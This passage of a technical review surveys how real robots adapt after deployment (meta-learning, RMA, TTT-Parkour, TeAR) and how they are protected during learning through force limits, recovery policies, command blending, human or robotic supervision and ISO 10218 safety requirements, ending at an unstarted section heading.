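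The DayDreamer experiments give more information about falls than the experiments with adapted dynamics models do. The A1's learning curve marks when the robot fell on its back, although the paper does not use these falls to measure damage. The team filtered out rapid motor commands to protect the motors and fitted the robot with a protective shell. They list wear and the possible need for repairs as a limitation, but measured neither.

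### Later work

Whether meta-learning is worth using depends partly on how much time the robot has to adapt. In *Enhancing Hardware Fault Tolerance in Machines with Reinforcement Learning Policy Gradient Algorithms*, Schoepp, Taghian and colleagues (2024) object that meta-learning requires a set of training tasks, although real faults are hard to predict. They instead introduced a fault in simulation and continued training with two ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms, SAC and PPO. They report that both outperformed Nagabandi and colleagues' methods on comparable tasks.

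However, with a restricted ankle on the simulated ant, SAC needed the equivalent of 1.2 days of movement to reach a level that PPO reached after about ten days. This indicates how well a robot might eventually perform if it could practise for that long, but a robot like Leo, whose gearboxes last for minutes of learning, would break first. Schoepp and colleagues measured return and learning time, not damage.

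By 2026, researchers had turned to other ways of reusing experience. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) describes DayDreamer as an early real-world example and discusses it alongside newer systems such as V-JEPA 2 and COSMOS. The field increasingly relies on large datasets. A model trained on far more varied data might need less correction on a new robot, but the argument about planners still applies wherever the model's predictions are wrong.

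Nguyen, Raha and colleagues (2026) report in their survey, *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids*, that most humanoid robots still do not adapt after deployment. They find that when robots do adapt, the changes are increasingly confined to small, reversible modules instead of the main weights, as with SHOES and SLowRL on quadrupeds.

Nguyen and colleagues also found no standard benchmark for humanoids that keep changing after deployment. They propose measuring "transient cost" alongside the speed of adaptation, the loss of old skills and any decline in safety. If transient cost included falls and wear, it would cover much of what the earlier experiments did not record.

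## Meta-learned policies on real robots

A robot can also adapt by changing its policy directly, without a dynamics model or a planner. This may take dozens of trial episodes on hardware, or none if the robot can infer the right change from its sensor readings or practice it in a simulator.

### Fifty short walks on the Minitaur

In *Rapidly Adaptable Legged Robots via Evolutionary Meta-Learning*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2020) adapted the weights of a walking policy by trial and error on a real Minitaur. They had meta-trained the policy in simulation, varying the robot's mass, motor strength, battery voltage and control delay, as well as the floor friction. Each training episode lasted up to three seconds.

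On the real robot, the inner loop is a form of hill climbing. In each round, the robot tries ten randomly altered copies of its policy, for one episode each, and keeps the best:

θ_(q+1) = argmax R(θ), with θ chosen from {θ_q, θ_q + αg₁, …, θ_q + αg₁₀}.

Here θ_q are the current weights, each g is a vector of random numbers, α sets the size of the changes, and R is the measured return. Five rounds take 50 episodes, or 150 seconds of walking.

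MAML's usual outer loop needs derivatives of the inner loop, but an inner loop that picks the best of several candidates has none. Song and colleagues therefore used an evolutionary outer loop. It shifts the starting weights slightly in a random direction and in the opposite direction, runs the whole adaptation from both points in simulation, and moves the weights towards the point that gave the better policy after adaptation.

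Hill climbing copes well with unreliable measurements. Suppose a good policy normally scores 10 and a mediocre one 8.5 (invented numbers). If the robot tested each policy five times and averaged the scores, one chance fall, scoring 0, would lower the good policy's average to 8, and the mediocre one would win. With one episode per candidate, a fall eliminates that candidate, but another good one can still win the round. Song and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the method still works when a limited number of the scores in each round are arbitrarily bad, although this does not protect the robot from the falls themselves.

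The random changes stay fixed for a whole episode, which avoids the shaking caused by fresh noise at every control step. However, a bad candidate controls the robot until the three-second episode ends or the robot falls.

The team ran two hardware tests. In the first, they cut the supply voltage from 16.8 to 10 volts, far below the training range, and fixed a 500-gram weight to the robot's right side, which made it veer right. Fifty episodes of adaptation doubled the return and straightened the path. In the second, they replaced the robot's rubber feet with tennis balls, which made it slip constantly. Adaptation clearly increased the distance it walked. A gradient-based version of MAML, given the same 50 episodes, did not improve in the first test and got worse in the second.

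These comparisons do not show that the trials were necessary. In simulation, a fixed policy trained by gradient methods with ordinary domain randomization outperformed the policy meta-trained by gradients. On hardware, the only fixed policy Song and colleagues tested was trained by evolution with domain randomization, so a stronger fixed policy might have coped with the weight or the tennis balls without any trials.

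Short episodes limited how long each bad gait lasted. The Minitaur's motors also drive its legs directly, so it has no gearboxes like those that failed on Leo. In simulation, however, the robot often fell soon after three seconds when its policy had been trained on three-second episodes, and adaptation had to correct this too. Song and colleagues list motor overheating among the reasons repeated runs differed, but they report return and the robot's path, not falls or wear.

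### Inserting plugs and gears

An arm that pushes a plug into a socket can move slowly and stop when it meets resistance, so its failed trials are much gentler than a fall. Schoettler, Nair and colleagues (2020) tested PEARL on a real Sawyer arm in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Industrial Insertion Tasks*, where the arm had to plug in a waterproof electrical connector and fit a 3D-printed gear onto a shaft.

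The simulated training tasks were cruder. A square block had to go into a slightly larger square hole, and the tasks differed in the size of the block, the distance the arm moved per command, and the error in the hole's assumed position, which was up to 5 mm in each direction. The policy receives a short list of numbers, z, that encodes the task. On the real arm only z changes. PEARL's belief about z is a product of bell curves Ψ, one for each recorded step c_n:

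q(z | c₁, …, c_N) ∝ Ψ(z | c₁) · … · Ψ(z | c_N).

If every step were equally informative, four times as much data would halve the width of the belief about z. The arm draws a value of z from this belief before each trial, so it searches widely at first and more narrowly as data accumulate.

The arm learned each real task in fewer than 20 trials. A trial has at most 50 movements of up to 2 mm, made at about 10 mm per second, so 20 trials take at most about 200 seconds of commanded movement. Training from scratch took two hours and 20 minutes. The table shows the success rates afterwards. The distances in the table are errors that the team added to the assumed position of the socket or shaft.

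| Method | Plug | Plug, ±2 mm | Plug, ±3 mm | Gear | Gear, ±2 mm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random search, no learning | 100% | 100% | 100% | 48% | 32% |
| Spiral search, no learning | 100% | 100% | 100% | 84% | 80% |
| Reinforcement learning from scratch | 100% | 32% | 0% | 100% | 92% |
| PEARL, meta-trained in simulation | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

For the plug, a simple search rule succeeded as often as the meta-learned policy, though it was usually slower. The case for meta-learning therefore depends on the gear results. All the reported rates are multiples of 4 per cent, which suggests 25 attempts per test. If so, a perfect score is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to 11 per cent.

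Several limits protected the hardware. The arm had to stay inside a cylinder 3 cm in radius and 4 cm high. If the vertical force exceeded 6 newtons after a movement, the arm backed off upwards. If a measured force exceeded 10 newtons during a movement, the arm stopped unless it was moving upwards. It checked the force only ten times a second during a movement, so it could travel about 1 mm between checks. Pressing one rigid part 1 mm into another can produce a large force, and Schoettler and colleagues do not report the peak forces.

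Random commands helped here, although they damage some robots. Always choosing the most likely command lowered success from 100 to 44 per cent on the plug with a 3 mm error, and from 100 to 84 per cent on the gear with a 2 mm error. The gear sometimes jammed at the top of the shaft, which did not happen in the simulator, and small random movements worked it loose. Such movements are probably harmless on a slow arm with a force limit, but a legged robot has no equivalent protection.

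The choice of training tasks also affected safety. When the simulated arm always started from the same position, small errors on the real arm carried it into unfamiliar positions, and the policy moved it steadily away from the goal. When the training tasks varied too much, sometimes every attempt on the real arm failed. The arm received a reward only for success, so it could not learn from failed attempts where the hole was.

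### Demonstrations in place of early trials

A person can supply the first successful examples so the robot avoids its worst early attempts. *Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning for Industrial Insertion* (Zhao, Luo and colleagues, 2021) combined this idea with a PEARL-style task code, z, on a KUKA arm. A person guides the arm through 20 demonstrations of a new insertion, and a network calculates z from them. If the resulting policy is not reliable enough, the arm continues with ordinary reinforcement learning, which updates all the weights.

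With the demonstrations alone, the arm succeeded in all 100 attempts on six of nine new connectors. On the other three, it succeeded 75, 99 and 99 times, and further learning raised each to 100.

A harder test was to insert a memory module into a computer motherboard, which requires considerable force on delicate parts. Zhao and colleagues considered training from scratch impractical because an untrained policy would easily damage the board. After the demonstrations, their policy succeeded in 82 of 100 attempts. After another 25 minutes of learning, it succeeded in all 100, and they report no damage to either part. Few adaptation studies provide such direct evidence about whether the robot damaged the objects it handled. But this evidence comes from one adaptation run, and they do not say how they inspected the parts or how hard the arm pressed.

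The method also required running poor policies earlier, to collect its training data. Zhao and colleagues ran reinforcement learning on 11 other plugs and pegs for an average of about 500 episodes each, or roughly 5,500 episodes of trial and error before the arm touched the motherboard. A factory could reasonably accept this if the practice parts are cheap and the later parts are expensive, or if it already has data from its existing machines. It generally makes sense to count damage during meta-training too, unless that training takes place in simulation.

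### Rapid Motor Adaptation

RMA, which Kumar and colleagues used on the A1 quadruped, keeps the policy's weights fixed and estimates friction and load from half a second of ordinary walking, so it needs no deliberate trials. All its clumsy behaviour occurs in simulation, during two phases of training.

The first phase trains the walking policy together with an encoder. The encoder takes 17 quantities available only in simulation, including the payload, its position, the strength of each motor and the local terrain height, and compresses them into the eight numbers z that the policy uses. This phase took 1.2 billion simulated time steps, or about 139 days of walking at 100 time steps a second.

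The second phase trains the network that will estimate z on the real robot. Kumar and colleagues let the simulated robot walk using this network's own estimates, starting before the network had been trained. The robot walked badly, so the estimator learned to identify the conditions from bad walking as well. If it had learned only from recordings of the robot walking well with the true z from the encoder, it might have failed at the first stumble. This phase took 80 million steps, or about nine days of walking.

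On hardware, the robot crossed a patch of oil with plastic wrapped around its feet in 90 per cent of runs. It walked over sand, mud and tall grass without failing, descended steps on a hiking trail in 70 per cent of trials, and crossed piles of cement and pebbles in 80 per cent. It also carried loads of up to 12 kg with a high success rate, although it had trained with at most 6 kg. With the estimator switched off and more than 8 kg on its back, the robot did not move forward but rarely fell, so its poor performance was fairly safe.

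Kumar and colleagues ran five trials of each method on the indoor tasks, but stopped after two if a method failed badly, to avoid damaging the robot. For the same reason, they limited the alternatives they tried on the real robot. They compared RMA only in simulation with a method that improves its estimate of z from trial walks. That method used 40,000 steps of data and succeeded 42 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent for RMA. Conditions changed often during these simulated episodes, which puts any method that adapts slowly at a disadvantage.

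The simulations also measured abrupt torque changes and ground impacts, which are both related to wear. Compared with a policy trained by domain randomization alone, RMA reduced the measure of abrupt torque changes by about a quarter, while ground impacts were about the same. On the real oily patch, knee torque settled at a slightly higher level after the robot adapted, so a long walk on oil could overheat the motors.

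RMA can fail in conditions that the simulator did not cover. The 12 kg load probably worked because its effect on the robot is similar to that of a 6 kg load, only stronger. A jammed knee might not resemble any combination of friction, payload and motor strength, and the estimator's eight output numbers would then match some other problem. Because RMA's network weights are fixed, the robot also cannot learn from a fall, whereas the hill-climbing Minitaur could have discarded a gait that made it fall.

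Some failures happen too suddenly for this approach to prevent. The A1 walked without cameras, so it detected a drop or a rock only when a leg reached it. Kumar and colleagues report that it failed after sudden falls on steps and when rocks obstructed several legs at once, and they recommend adding vision.

### Rehearsing on a scanned terrain

A robot that can see a difficulty before attempting it can first adapt to it in a simulator. *TTT-Parkour* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) did this with a Unitree G1 humanoid, which had to cross rows of wedges, stakes, boxes and narrow beams without touching the ground.

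The robot starts with a policy trained for about five days on randomly generated terrain. When it faces a new obstacle course, a person records the course with a camera that measures colour and depth. A network turns the colour images into a three-dimensional model, and the depth readings correct the model's scale. A program then aligns the model with gravity and the direction of travel. Capture and reconstruction take two minutes and ten seconds. After that, 4,096 simulated robots train on the model, typically for about eight minutes, and the real robot receives the resulting policy, which it does not update further on the course.

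In simulation, the adapted policies crossed each of 13 real courses in at least 99 per cent of attempts, while the original policy succeeded in less than 10 per cent of attempts on nine of them. In hardware tests with five trials per course, the original policy failed every trial on most of the hard courses, while the adapted policies succeeded in more than 60 per cent of trials on most of them.

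The simulated attempts cannot harm the robot, so the remaining risk is in the first real crossing. The simulated success rate is a poor guide to that risk. Zhu and colleagues compared ways of building the model on four courses. With their own method, the real robot succeeded in 17 of 20 trials, although the simulated success rate was above 99 per cent on each course. The robot crossed the wedge course in all five trials, but five trials are too few to rule out a real failure rate as high as 45 per cent. In a failed crossing, a humanoid could fall off a raised platform. Zhu and colleagues do not report what happened to the robot when it failed.

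An inaccurate model can cause such a failure. When the team built the model from a phone scan, or by hand, the robot succeeded in only 6 of the 20 trials. Zhu and colleagues point out that if the reconstruction makes stakes or beams much too small, the simulated robots cannot learn to cross them. The team would notice that error before deployment. If the reconstruction makes the stakes too large, training can succeed, and the real robot may step on an edge that its policy treats as solid ground. A scan of the terrain's shape also does not directly measure grip or show whether a stake is loose.

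Nguyen and colleagues cite TTT-Parkour as an example of a humanoid improving itself after deployment. That seems generous, because their definition requires the robot to have some way of initiating changes itself, and in TTT-Parkour a person makes the scan. They also propose requiring a new policy to pass a check in a learned world model before it replaces the old one. But all 13 of Zhu and colleagues' policies would have passed a simulated test with a 97 per cent threshold, including those that later failed on the real robot. Such a check can reject policies that fail in the model, but it cannot detect errors in the model itself.

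### Correcting for hot motors

A scan of the terrain also says nothing about the robot's own condition, which changes as it works. Motors weaken when they heat up, and the same command then produces less movement. Sagar and Senanayake (2026), in *Test-Time Adaptation of Manipulation Policies Under Actuator Degradation*, adapt to this without trial episodes. Their method, TeAR, reads the temperature, current and voltage that many motors already report, and corrects each command of a frozen policy:

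a′ = clip(γa + δ, −1, 1),

γ = 1 + 0.75 g tanh u, δ = 0.30 g tanh v.

Here a is the original command, and u and v are the outputs of a small network. The gate g rises from 0 when the motors are in their normal range to 1 when they are under severe stress, and the clip function keeps the result between −1 and 1. When g is 0, the command does not change. When g is 1, a command of 0.4 can become anything from −0.2 to 1.0, so the correction can be large enough to reverse the movement.

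The network learns from a formula that divides each command by the motor's assumed remaining capacity. At 59°C, for example, the assumed capacity is about half of the full amount, so the network learns to nearly double the command. Sagar and Senanayake chose these capacity curves for their simulations and did not fit them to a particular motor.

TeAR was tested on a small SO-101 arm that had to lift a cube. With cool motors, the arm succeeded in all 20 trials with or without the correction. When the shoulder motor was hot, the correction raised successes from 15 to 17 out of 20, and when the shoulder and wrist motors were both hot, from 14 to 17. The combined gain is five successes in 40 trials, which could easily be chance.

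The simulated tests covered more policies, including OpenVLA, a seven-billion-parameter model that controls an arm from images and language. TeAR raised OpenVLA's success rate on a lifting task with hot motors from 50 to 65 per cent. Sagar and Senanayake also report that an RMA-style method made a smaller policy slightly worse on average, while TeAR raised its success rate by 18 percentage points. But they implemented the RMA-style method themselves, and the tests used the same family of capacity curves that TeAR had learned from. When they changed the curves, TeAR's average gain across four combinations of policy and task was 6 points (95 per cent confidence interval about 0 to 11).

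It is unclear whether this kind of correction protects the hardware, because a larger command to a hot motor may draw more current and heat it further. Unlike Qian and colleagues, Sagar and Senanayake do not penalize heating when they train TeAR to restore the intended movement. They do not report how the correction affected motor temperatures. They guarantee that TeAR leaves commands unchanged on a cool robot, but they say this does not establish safety under stress.

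Wear is a related problem for large policies. According to Sagar and Senanayake, the developers of a version of OpenVLA saw a two-armed robot's success rate drop sharply within weeks of training and attributed the drop to wear in a few joints. Motor readings might reveal some of this wear, but TeAR's hardware test covered only heat.

### Trials needed and damage recorded

The table lists the real-world experience each method needs for a new situation, excluding data collected during meta-training. None of the papers reports measured wear on the real robot among its main results.

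| Method | Robot | Real trials needed to adapt | Was damage measured? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary meta-learning (Song and colleagues) | Minitaur quadruped | 50 episodes, 150 seconds | No |
| PEARL for insertion (Schoettler and colleagues) | Sawyer arm | Fewer than 20 | No, but the arm had force limits |
| Meta-learning from demonstrations (Zhao and colleagues) | KUKA arm | 20 demonstrations, then up to 27 minutes of learning if needed | No measurement, but no damage reported to the memory module or motherboard |
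| RMA (Kumar and colleagues) | A1 quadruped | None, only half a second of ordinary movement | No, only success, falls and distance |
| TTT-Parkour (Zhu and colleagues) | G1 humanoid | None, only a scan and usually about 8 minutes of simulated practice | No, only success |
| TeAR (Sagar and Senanayake) | SO-101 arm | None, only motor readings | No, temperature served as an input |

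## Hard limits, recovery policies and human supervision

A well-prepared learner makes fewer mistakes, but the robot still needs protection from those that remain. That protection has to work even when the policy and the critic are both wrong. It can range from a simple cap on motor current to a second robot that holds the first one up.

### Fixed limits and the emergency stop

A fixed limit is a bound on torque, speed or position that the policy cannot change. Engineers usually build it into the low-level controller that turns the policy's commands into motor currents. Laboratories still rely on simple measures, such as a current limit (Javed et al., 2026) or human operators (As et al., 2026).

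One limit suits arms that have to touch things. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, used it in HIL-SERL, a system for training real arms from camera images. The low-level controller makes the arm behave like a spring attached to the position that the policy requests:

F ≈ k(x_ref − x).

Here x is the hand's position, x_ref the target position, and k the stiffness. If k is 1,000 newtons per metre and the policy sets a target 10 cm inside the table (both values are invented), the arm would press on the table with 100 newtons. If the controller keeps x_ref within 1 cm of x, the force stays near 10 newtons, whatever target the policy sets. For fast tasks such as flipping an object in a pan, Luo and colleagues let the policy command forces directly. A limit on x_ref cannot help there, so the designer has to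 cap the commanded forces.

Fixed limits apply to one command at a time, so a sequence of permitted commands can still be harmful. Leo's gears wore out because the voltage reversed too often, although it stayed within its limits, and a quadruped can fall over without exceeding any torque limit. Tight limits can also cause falls, as PADA's limit on voltage changes seems to have done in the Leo study.

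An emergency stop takes all control away from the policy. When someone presses a button or a monitor detects a fault, the motors brake or lose power. This usually works for an arm on a fixed base because its brakes can hold it in place indefinitely, though a stopped arm may keep pressing someone's hand against a table.

### Why stopping can topple a walking robot

A moving body needs somewhere to put its feet if it is to stop without falling. In the simplest model, which treats the robot as an upside-down pendulum, that place is the capture point:

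x_c = x + v√(h/g),

where x and v are the body's horizontal position and speed, h is its height, and g is the acceleration due to gravity. For a quadruped whose body is 25 cm above the floor and drifting sideways at 0.5 metres per second, the capture point is 8 cm to the side of the body. If the robot freezes and that point lies outside the area between its feet, it tips over.

A quadruped with all four feet on the floor can often freeze safely, but it may fall if it freezes mid-trot, when only two feet are down. A humanoid faces the same risk because it spends much of its walk on one foot. Cutting the power is worse than freezing, since the legs may fold. A walking robot therefore needs a controller that keeps working until the robot is standing still.

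*Robot Trains Robot* (Hu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers typically suspend humanoids from a fixed gantry during real-world trials. The gantry prevents hard falls, but it also restricts where the robot can walk and often pulls it off balance.

### A recovery policy on a real quadruped

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion*, replaced the emergency stop with a recovery policy, a separate controller that brings the robot back to a stable stance. The learner controls the robot until its state enters a trigger set. For the A1, the recovery policy takes over if any of these conditions holds:

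- The body is lower than 20 cm or higher than 30 cm.
- It tilts by more than 0.26 radians, or 15 degrees, in roll or pitch.
- It moves sideways faster than 0.5 metres per second.
- It rolls faster than 0.5 radians per second.

The robot counts as fallen when its body height drops below 10 cm, so the takeover should begin well before that. Yang and colleagues chose the initial thresholds to keep the capture point within 10 cm. At the permitted heights and the sideways speed limit, the pendulum formula puts it 7 to 9 cm away. They then tuned the thresholds on the real robot while it followed a random policy. Any falls during that tuning would count against the method, although they are not part of the training runs described below.

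The next decision is when to return control. If the learner got it back as soon as the robot left the trigger set, it might steer straight back in. The full method therefore looks ahead with an approximate model,

s′ = As + Ba,

which treats the robot as a single rigid body that its feet push against the ground. The program applies the learner's commands in this model for w steps. It returns control only if none of the predicted states is in the trigger set.

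During a takeover, the program stores the command the learner proposed, along with the reward minus a penalty of 1. Each takeover therefore lowers the learner's return, so training should move the learner away from the trigger set.

Yang and colleagues tested the look-ahead on a simulated Laikago, a 24 kg quadruped, which had to learn a "catwalk" with its left and right feet close together. Without look-ahead, the robot fell 551 times during training. Looking 20 steps ahead, about a third of a second, reduced this to 204. It also increased the recovery policy's time in control from 106,000 steps to about 194,000, but the final reward was only slightly lower. Halving the limits on sideways speed and rolling prevented fewer falls, reducing them from 335 to 275, and cut the reward by more than half.

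On hardware, the A1 learned three tasks. The last column gives the share of steps on which the recovery policy was in control.

| Task | Training data | Falls | Recovery policy in control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking with less energy | 45 minutes | 0 | 20%, falling to near 0% |
| Catwalk | 29 minutes | 0 | 6.8% before the first update |
| Balancing on two legs | 28 minutes | Fewer than 5 | 82.5%, falling to 67.5% |

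The robot learned to walk using 34 per cent less energy than its standard trot, and it narrowed its stance by 41 per cent. These times add up to 102 minutes, although the paper's abstract gives 115. The 74 minutes without a fall are good evidence that the method works on these tasks, but at 95 per cent confidence the true rate could still be as high as 2.4 falls an hour.

The hardware version was also simpler than the one used in simulation. The robot could not compute the look-ahead fast enough, so the recovery policy took over for one second at a time. This policy was a conventional controller, tuned in simulation, that plans forces with a physical model. The learner adjusted only the rhythm of the gait and the position of the feet, while a similar model-based controller calculated the joint torques. The experiment therefore supports using a fixed trigger and a conventional recovery controller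 with a learner whose choices are restricted.

Yang and colleagues did not train the real robot without protection for comparison, because they expected it to fall before it had collected the ten walks needed for one update. The best available comparison is in SLowRL, where a safety filter prevented many of the failures under full fine-tuning.

### When the rescue comes too late

A trigger has to fire while the recovery policy can still save the robot. In the pendulum model, a lean grows by a factor of about 2.7 every √(h/g) seconds, which is 0.16 seconds for an A1. Suppose that the recovery policy can save the robot from leans of up to 20 degrees (an invented figure). A robot that tips through the 15-degree threshold gets there in

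0.16 × ln(20/15) ≈ 0.05 seconds.

If a 7 kg box on the robot's back lowers the limit to 16 degrees, only 0.01 seconds remain, just over one step of a policy that runs 125 times a second. Thresholds tuned on the unloaded robot would then be too loose.

Switching to the recovery policy can also unbalance the robot. In simulation, 9.5 per cent of training runs ended in a fall when the robot was learning to pace, moving both legs on the same side together, compared with 2.5 per cent for the catwalk. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the sudden change to the recovery policy's different gait, which made the robot wobble. They also say the recovery policy sometimes fails on the real robot because both the policy and the trigger set are imperfect.

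A recovery policy trained in simulation has its own sim-to-real gap. Yang and colleagues tried a learned recovery policy on the real A1 and found that the conventional controller worked better, possibly because it had fewer parameters to tune to the simulator. Their method keeps the recovery policy fixed, so real data can correct the learner's errors but not the recovery policy's. They prove a bound on how far model errors can make a robot with linear dynamics stray from its planned path, but this does not limit the number of falls.

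### Blending instead of switching

Abrupt takeovers can also interfere with learning. During a takeover, the robot's behavior does not depend on what the learner proposes, so the critic cannot learn which proposals are good. Penalizing takeovers teaches the learner to avoid the states that trigger them, but not what to do once it is in those states.

AutoSafe, the method that Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, propose, mixes the two commands:

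ã = (1 − λ)a + λa_safe.

Here a is the learner's command, a_safe is the command of a fixed safe controller, and λ is the safe controller's share. The share depends on a safety margin m, which is 1 when the robot is well inside its safe region and 0 at the boundary:

λ = (exp(p(1 − m)) − 1) / (exp(p) − 1).

The parameter p determines how close the system gets to the boundary before the safe controller takes much control, and AutoSafe learns a value for it between 1 and 25. At a margin of 0.3, the safe controller's share of control, λ, is 59 per cent when p is 1, 22 per cent when p is 5, and less than 0.1 per cent when p is 25. AutoSafe therefore acts almost like a switch when p is near 25. At the boundary itself, λ is 1 for every p, so the safe controller has full control.

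Blending also reduces exploration near danger. If the learner's random commands have a spread of σ, the robot's commands have a spread of (1 − λ)σ, which is 41 per cent of σ when λ is 0.59.

To test the effect on learning, Cao and colleagues simulated a cart that balances a pole. The safe controller always pulled the cart towards the centre, but the task was to hold it up to 20 cm away. With abrupt switching, takeovers became less frequent at first, but when the target was off-centre they stopped declining after about 20,000 steps, and the critic's error rose sharply at the same time. With blending, the safe controller's share continued to fall.

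The difference was largest on a simulated quadrotor, where AutoSafe earned an average return of 741 with no violations, while abrupt switching earned 17.5 with 50 violations. On a simulated quadruped, both methods had almost no violations, and their returns varied too much to tell which earned more.

Whether AutoSafe avoids violations also depends on the safety margin the designer chooses. The quadruped had no violations when the safe controller took full control halfway to the edge of the certified region. When the controller took full control only at the edge, the average return rose from 2,015 to 3,485, but training runs averaged one violation each. If that violation is a fall on expensive hardware, the extra return may not be worth it.

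The hardware test used a real cart and pole, with a Raspberry Pi, a small cheap computer, running the policy fifty times a second while a separate workstation sent it updated weights. Over three runs, performance improved and the safe controller's share declined. Cao and colleagues describe the learning as safe, but even three flawless runs would be compatible with a failure rate of 63 per cent per run. A cart and pole is also an unusually favourable case because its state has only four numbers, and engineers can calculate offline a simple controller and the region from which it should recover. That calculation is much less reliable for a legged robot on unfamiliar ground.

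Averaging two commands can be dangerous too. If the learner steers left around a post and the safe controller steers right, the robot may drive straight into it. Cao and colleagues show that a blend of two permitted commands stays within the permitted range, but a permitted command can still be the wrong one. Switching avoids this problem, so blending seems best where the safe action differs from the learner's mainly in degree, as when it slows the robot down.

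### People who take over

When nobody can write down a reliable trigger for intervention, a person can decide when to intervene. In HIL-SERL, an operator watches the arm and takes over with a 3D mouse when it gets stuck or is heading for an unrecoverable state. The learner trains on these corrections alongside its own attempts. The operator intervenes often at first and less as the policy improves.

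Besides the corrections, each task required other human work. Before training, Luo and colleagues collected 20 to 30 demonstrations per task and spent about five minutes gathering examples of success and failure to train the network that supplies the reward. Training then took 1 to 2.5 hours on most tasks, and six hours for fitting a timing belt onto pulleys. The total for the twelve separately trained tasks was nearly 24 hours. For some tasks, a person also had to reset the objects by hand.

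In testing, the trained policies succeeded 100 per cent of the time on every one of these tasks, while policies that imitated the same amount of human data averaged about 50 per cent. A computer started up after the arm had assembled parts of it, including its memory and solid-state drive. Luo and colleagues take this as evidence that training had not damaged the components. This is better evidence than a success rate alone, although a computer can start even if its components have worn pins.

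Later papers often report an intervention rate. *ReF-HIL* (2026), which compares four human-supervised methods on a real UR5e arm, defines it as the average share of an episode's steps that the person controls. This measures the time spent correcting the robot, but not the time spent watching it. An operator who watches for two hours and steers for six minutes of that time has an intervention rate of about 5 per cent.

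*FlowDAgger* (Murray, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tries to learn more from each human correction. It starts with a large pretrained policy that turns random noise into movements. When a person corrects the arm, the method works backwards to find the noise that would have produced the corrected movement. A small network then learns to supply such noise, while the large policy stays frozen. In simulation, 50 attempts per task raised the average success rate over twelve tasks by 25 percentage points. A similar method that explored without corrections barely improved in the same number of attempts. If this result holds on hardware, corrections could prevent many of the failed attempts a robot would otherwise make.

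Human supervision works because most arms move slowly enough for a person to react. In the pendulum model, an A1's lean grows almost fivefold in the quarter of a second an operator might need to respond. Luo and colleagues had the same problem with an arm that whips a block out of a Jenga tower. They considered live corrections impractical and gave the learner 30 demonstrations instead.

### A robot arm as the supervisor

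A machine can react faster than a person and does not get tired. Hu and colleagues used a UR5 arm to hold up ToddlerBot, a 56 cm, 3.4 kg humanoid, while it learned to walk on a treadmill. Four elastic ropes connect the arm to the humanoid's shoulders, and a sensor measures the force between them. The arm yields when the humanoid moves horizontally but supports it from above. If the humanoid leans too far or pulls too hard, the arm lifts it and starts a new attempt.

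Over 50,000 steps, the arm gradually came down by 2 cm until it carried almost none of the weight. Hu and colleagues also restricted the learning by freezing the walking policy and adjusting only a short list of numbers that describes the robot's physics, similar to the summary in RMA. Twenty minutes of training doubled the walking speed. In a test at 0.15 metres per second, the trained robot pulled on the arm with an average vertical force of 0.95 newtons, or 3 per cent of its weight, compared with 11 per cent before training. When they updated the whole policy instead, its performance improved at first and then collapsed.

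In a second experiment, the robot hung from the arm and learned from scratch to swing itself in 15 minutes. It swung best when the arm had helped it for part of the training, probably because this gave the critic early examples of good swings.

The arm catches and resets the robot in place of a person, but someone still has to plan the training. Hu and colleagues designed and tuned each support schedule by hand. Their arm can carry only 5 kg, so a full-sized humanoid would need an industrial arm or a crane with a force sensor. Either machine could injure someone, so engineers have to include it in their risk assessment.

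### Learners that rely on rescue

Effective protection can keep a policy from learning to avoid mistakes, because it removes their consequences. Hu and colleagues showed this by keeping the arm supporting their robot at its initial height throughout training. The reward rose quickly because the policy exploited the support, but performance collapsed when they lowered the arm by 2 cm for the test.

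Human help can have a similar effect. Luo and colleagues warn operators against repeatedly taking over for long stretches that end in success, because the critic then attributes the person's success to the policy and overestimates the value of the states before the takeover. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) argues more broadly that existing methods assign credit wrongly because they treat every step of a human-assisted success alike. *Res-HIL* (2026) uses the timing of takeovers to shape the reward, much as Yang and colleagues' penalty does.

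How much this reliance matters depends on whether the protection will stay. A person who supervises training eventually leaves, and the policy then has to work alone. A recovery policy can stay on the robot permanently, so occasional use is no great concern, but frequent use is riskier because each rescue can fail. If one rescue in a thousand fails and the robot needs ten a minute (invented figures), it will fall about once every 100 minutes. Yang and colleagues' two-legged balancer still spent two thirds of its time under the recovery policy, so its low number of falls mostly reflects how well that policy works.

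### Force and speed near people

A policy that performs well on average can still injure a person standing next to the robot, so ISO 10218, the main international safety standard for industrial robots, sets requirements for the whole installation. Its 2025 edition covers two ways for robots to share a workspace with people, both taken from an earlier technical specification, ISO/TS 15066.

One of them keeps the robot and the person apart while the robot moves. Leaving out allowances for sensor errors, the distance they need is

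S = v_p(t_r + t_s) + v_r t_r + d_s.

Here v_p is the person's walking speed, v_r the robot's speed, t_r the system's reaction time, t_s the robot's stopping time, and d_s the distance it covers while braking. With a person walking at 1.6 metres per second, a robot moving at 1 metre per second, a reaction time of 0.1 seconds, a stopping time of 0.4 seconds and a braking distance of 0.2 metres, S is 1.1 metres. An adapting policy may learn to move faster, which increases v_r, t_s and d_s. The engineer should therefore calculate S from the highest speed the hardware permits, not from the policy's speed at installation.

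The other approach allows contact but limits its force and pressure, with different limits for different parts of the body. For a brief collision, one can treat the body part as a spring of stiffness k. The collision's energy is then ½μv² = F²/2k, where μ is the combined effective mass of the robot and the body part. The highest permissible speed is

v = F/√(μk).

For a force limit of 150 newtons, a stiffness of 50,000 newtons per metre and an effective mass of 2 kg (invented values), the speed limit is 0.47 metres per second. A heavier tool lowers this speed limit, so an arm that adapts to a new payload may also have to slow down.

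Both approaches assume that the robot becomes harmless once it stops, or at least that engineers can control the force of contact. Neither assumption holds for a humanoid that loses its balance. A 60 kg humanoid whose centre of mass drops by half a metre releases nearly 300 joules, compared with about 0.2 joules for the collision in the example. ISO has begun work on a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay upright. Until engineers have agreed requirements for such robots, the most dependable protection is to keep people out of the area the robot could fall into.

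### What a certificate can cover

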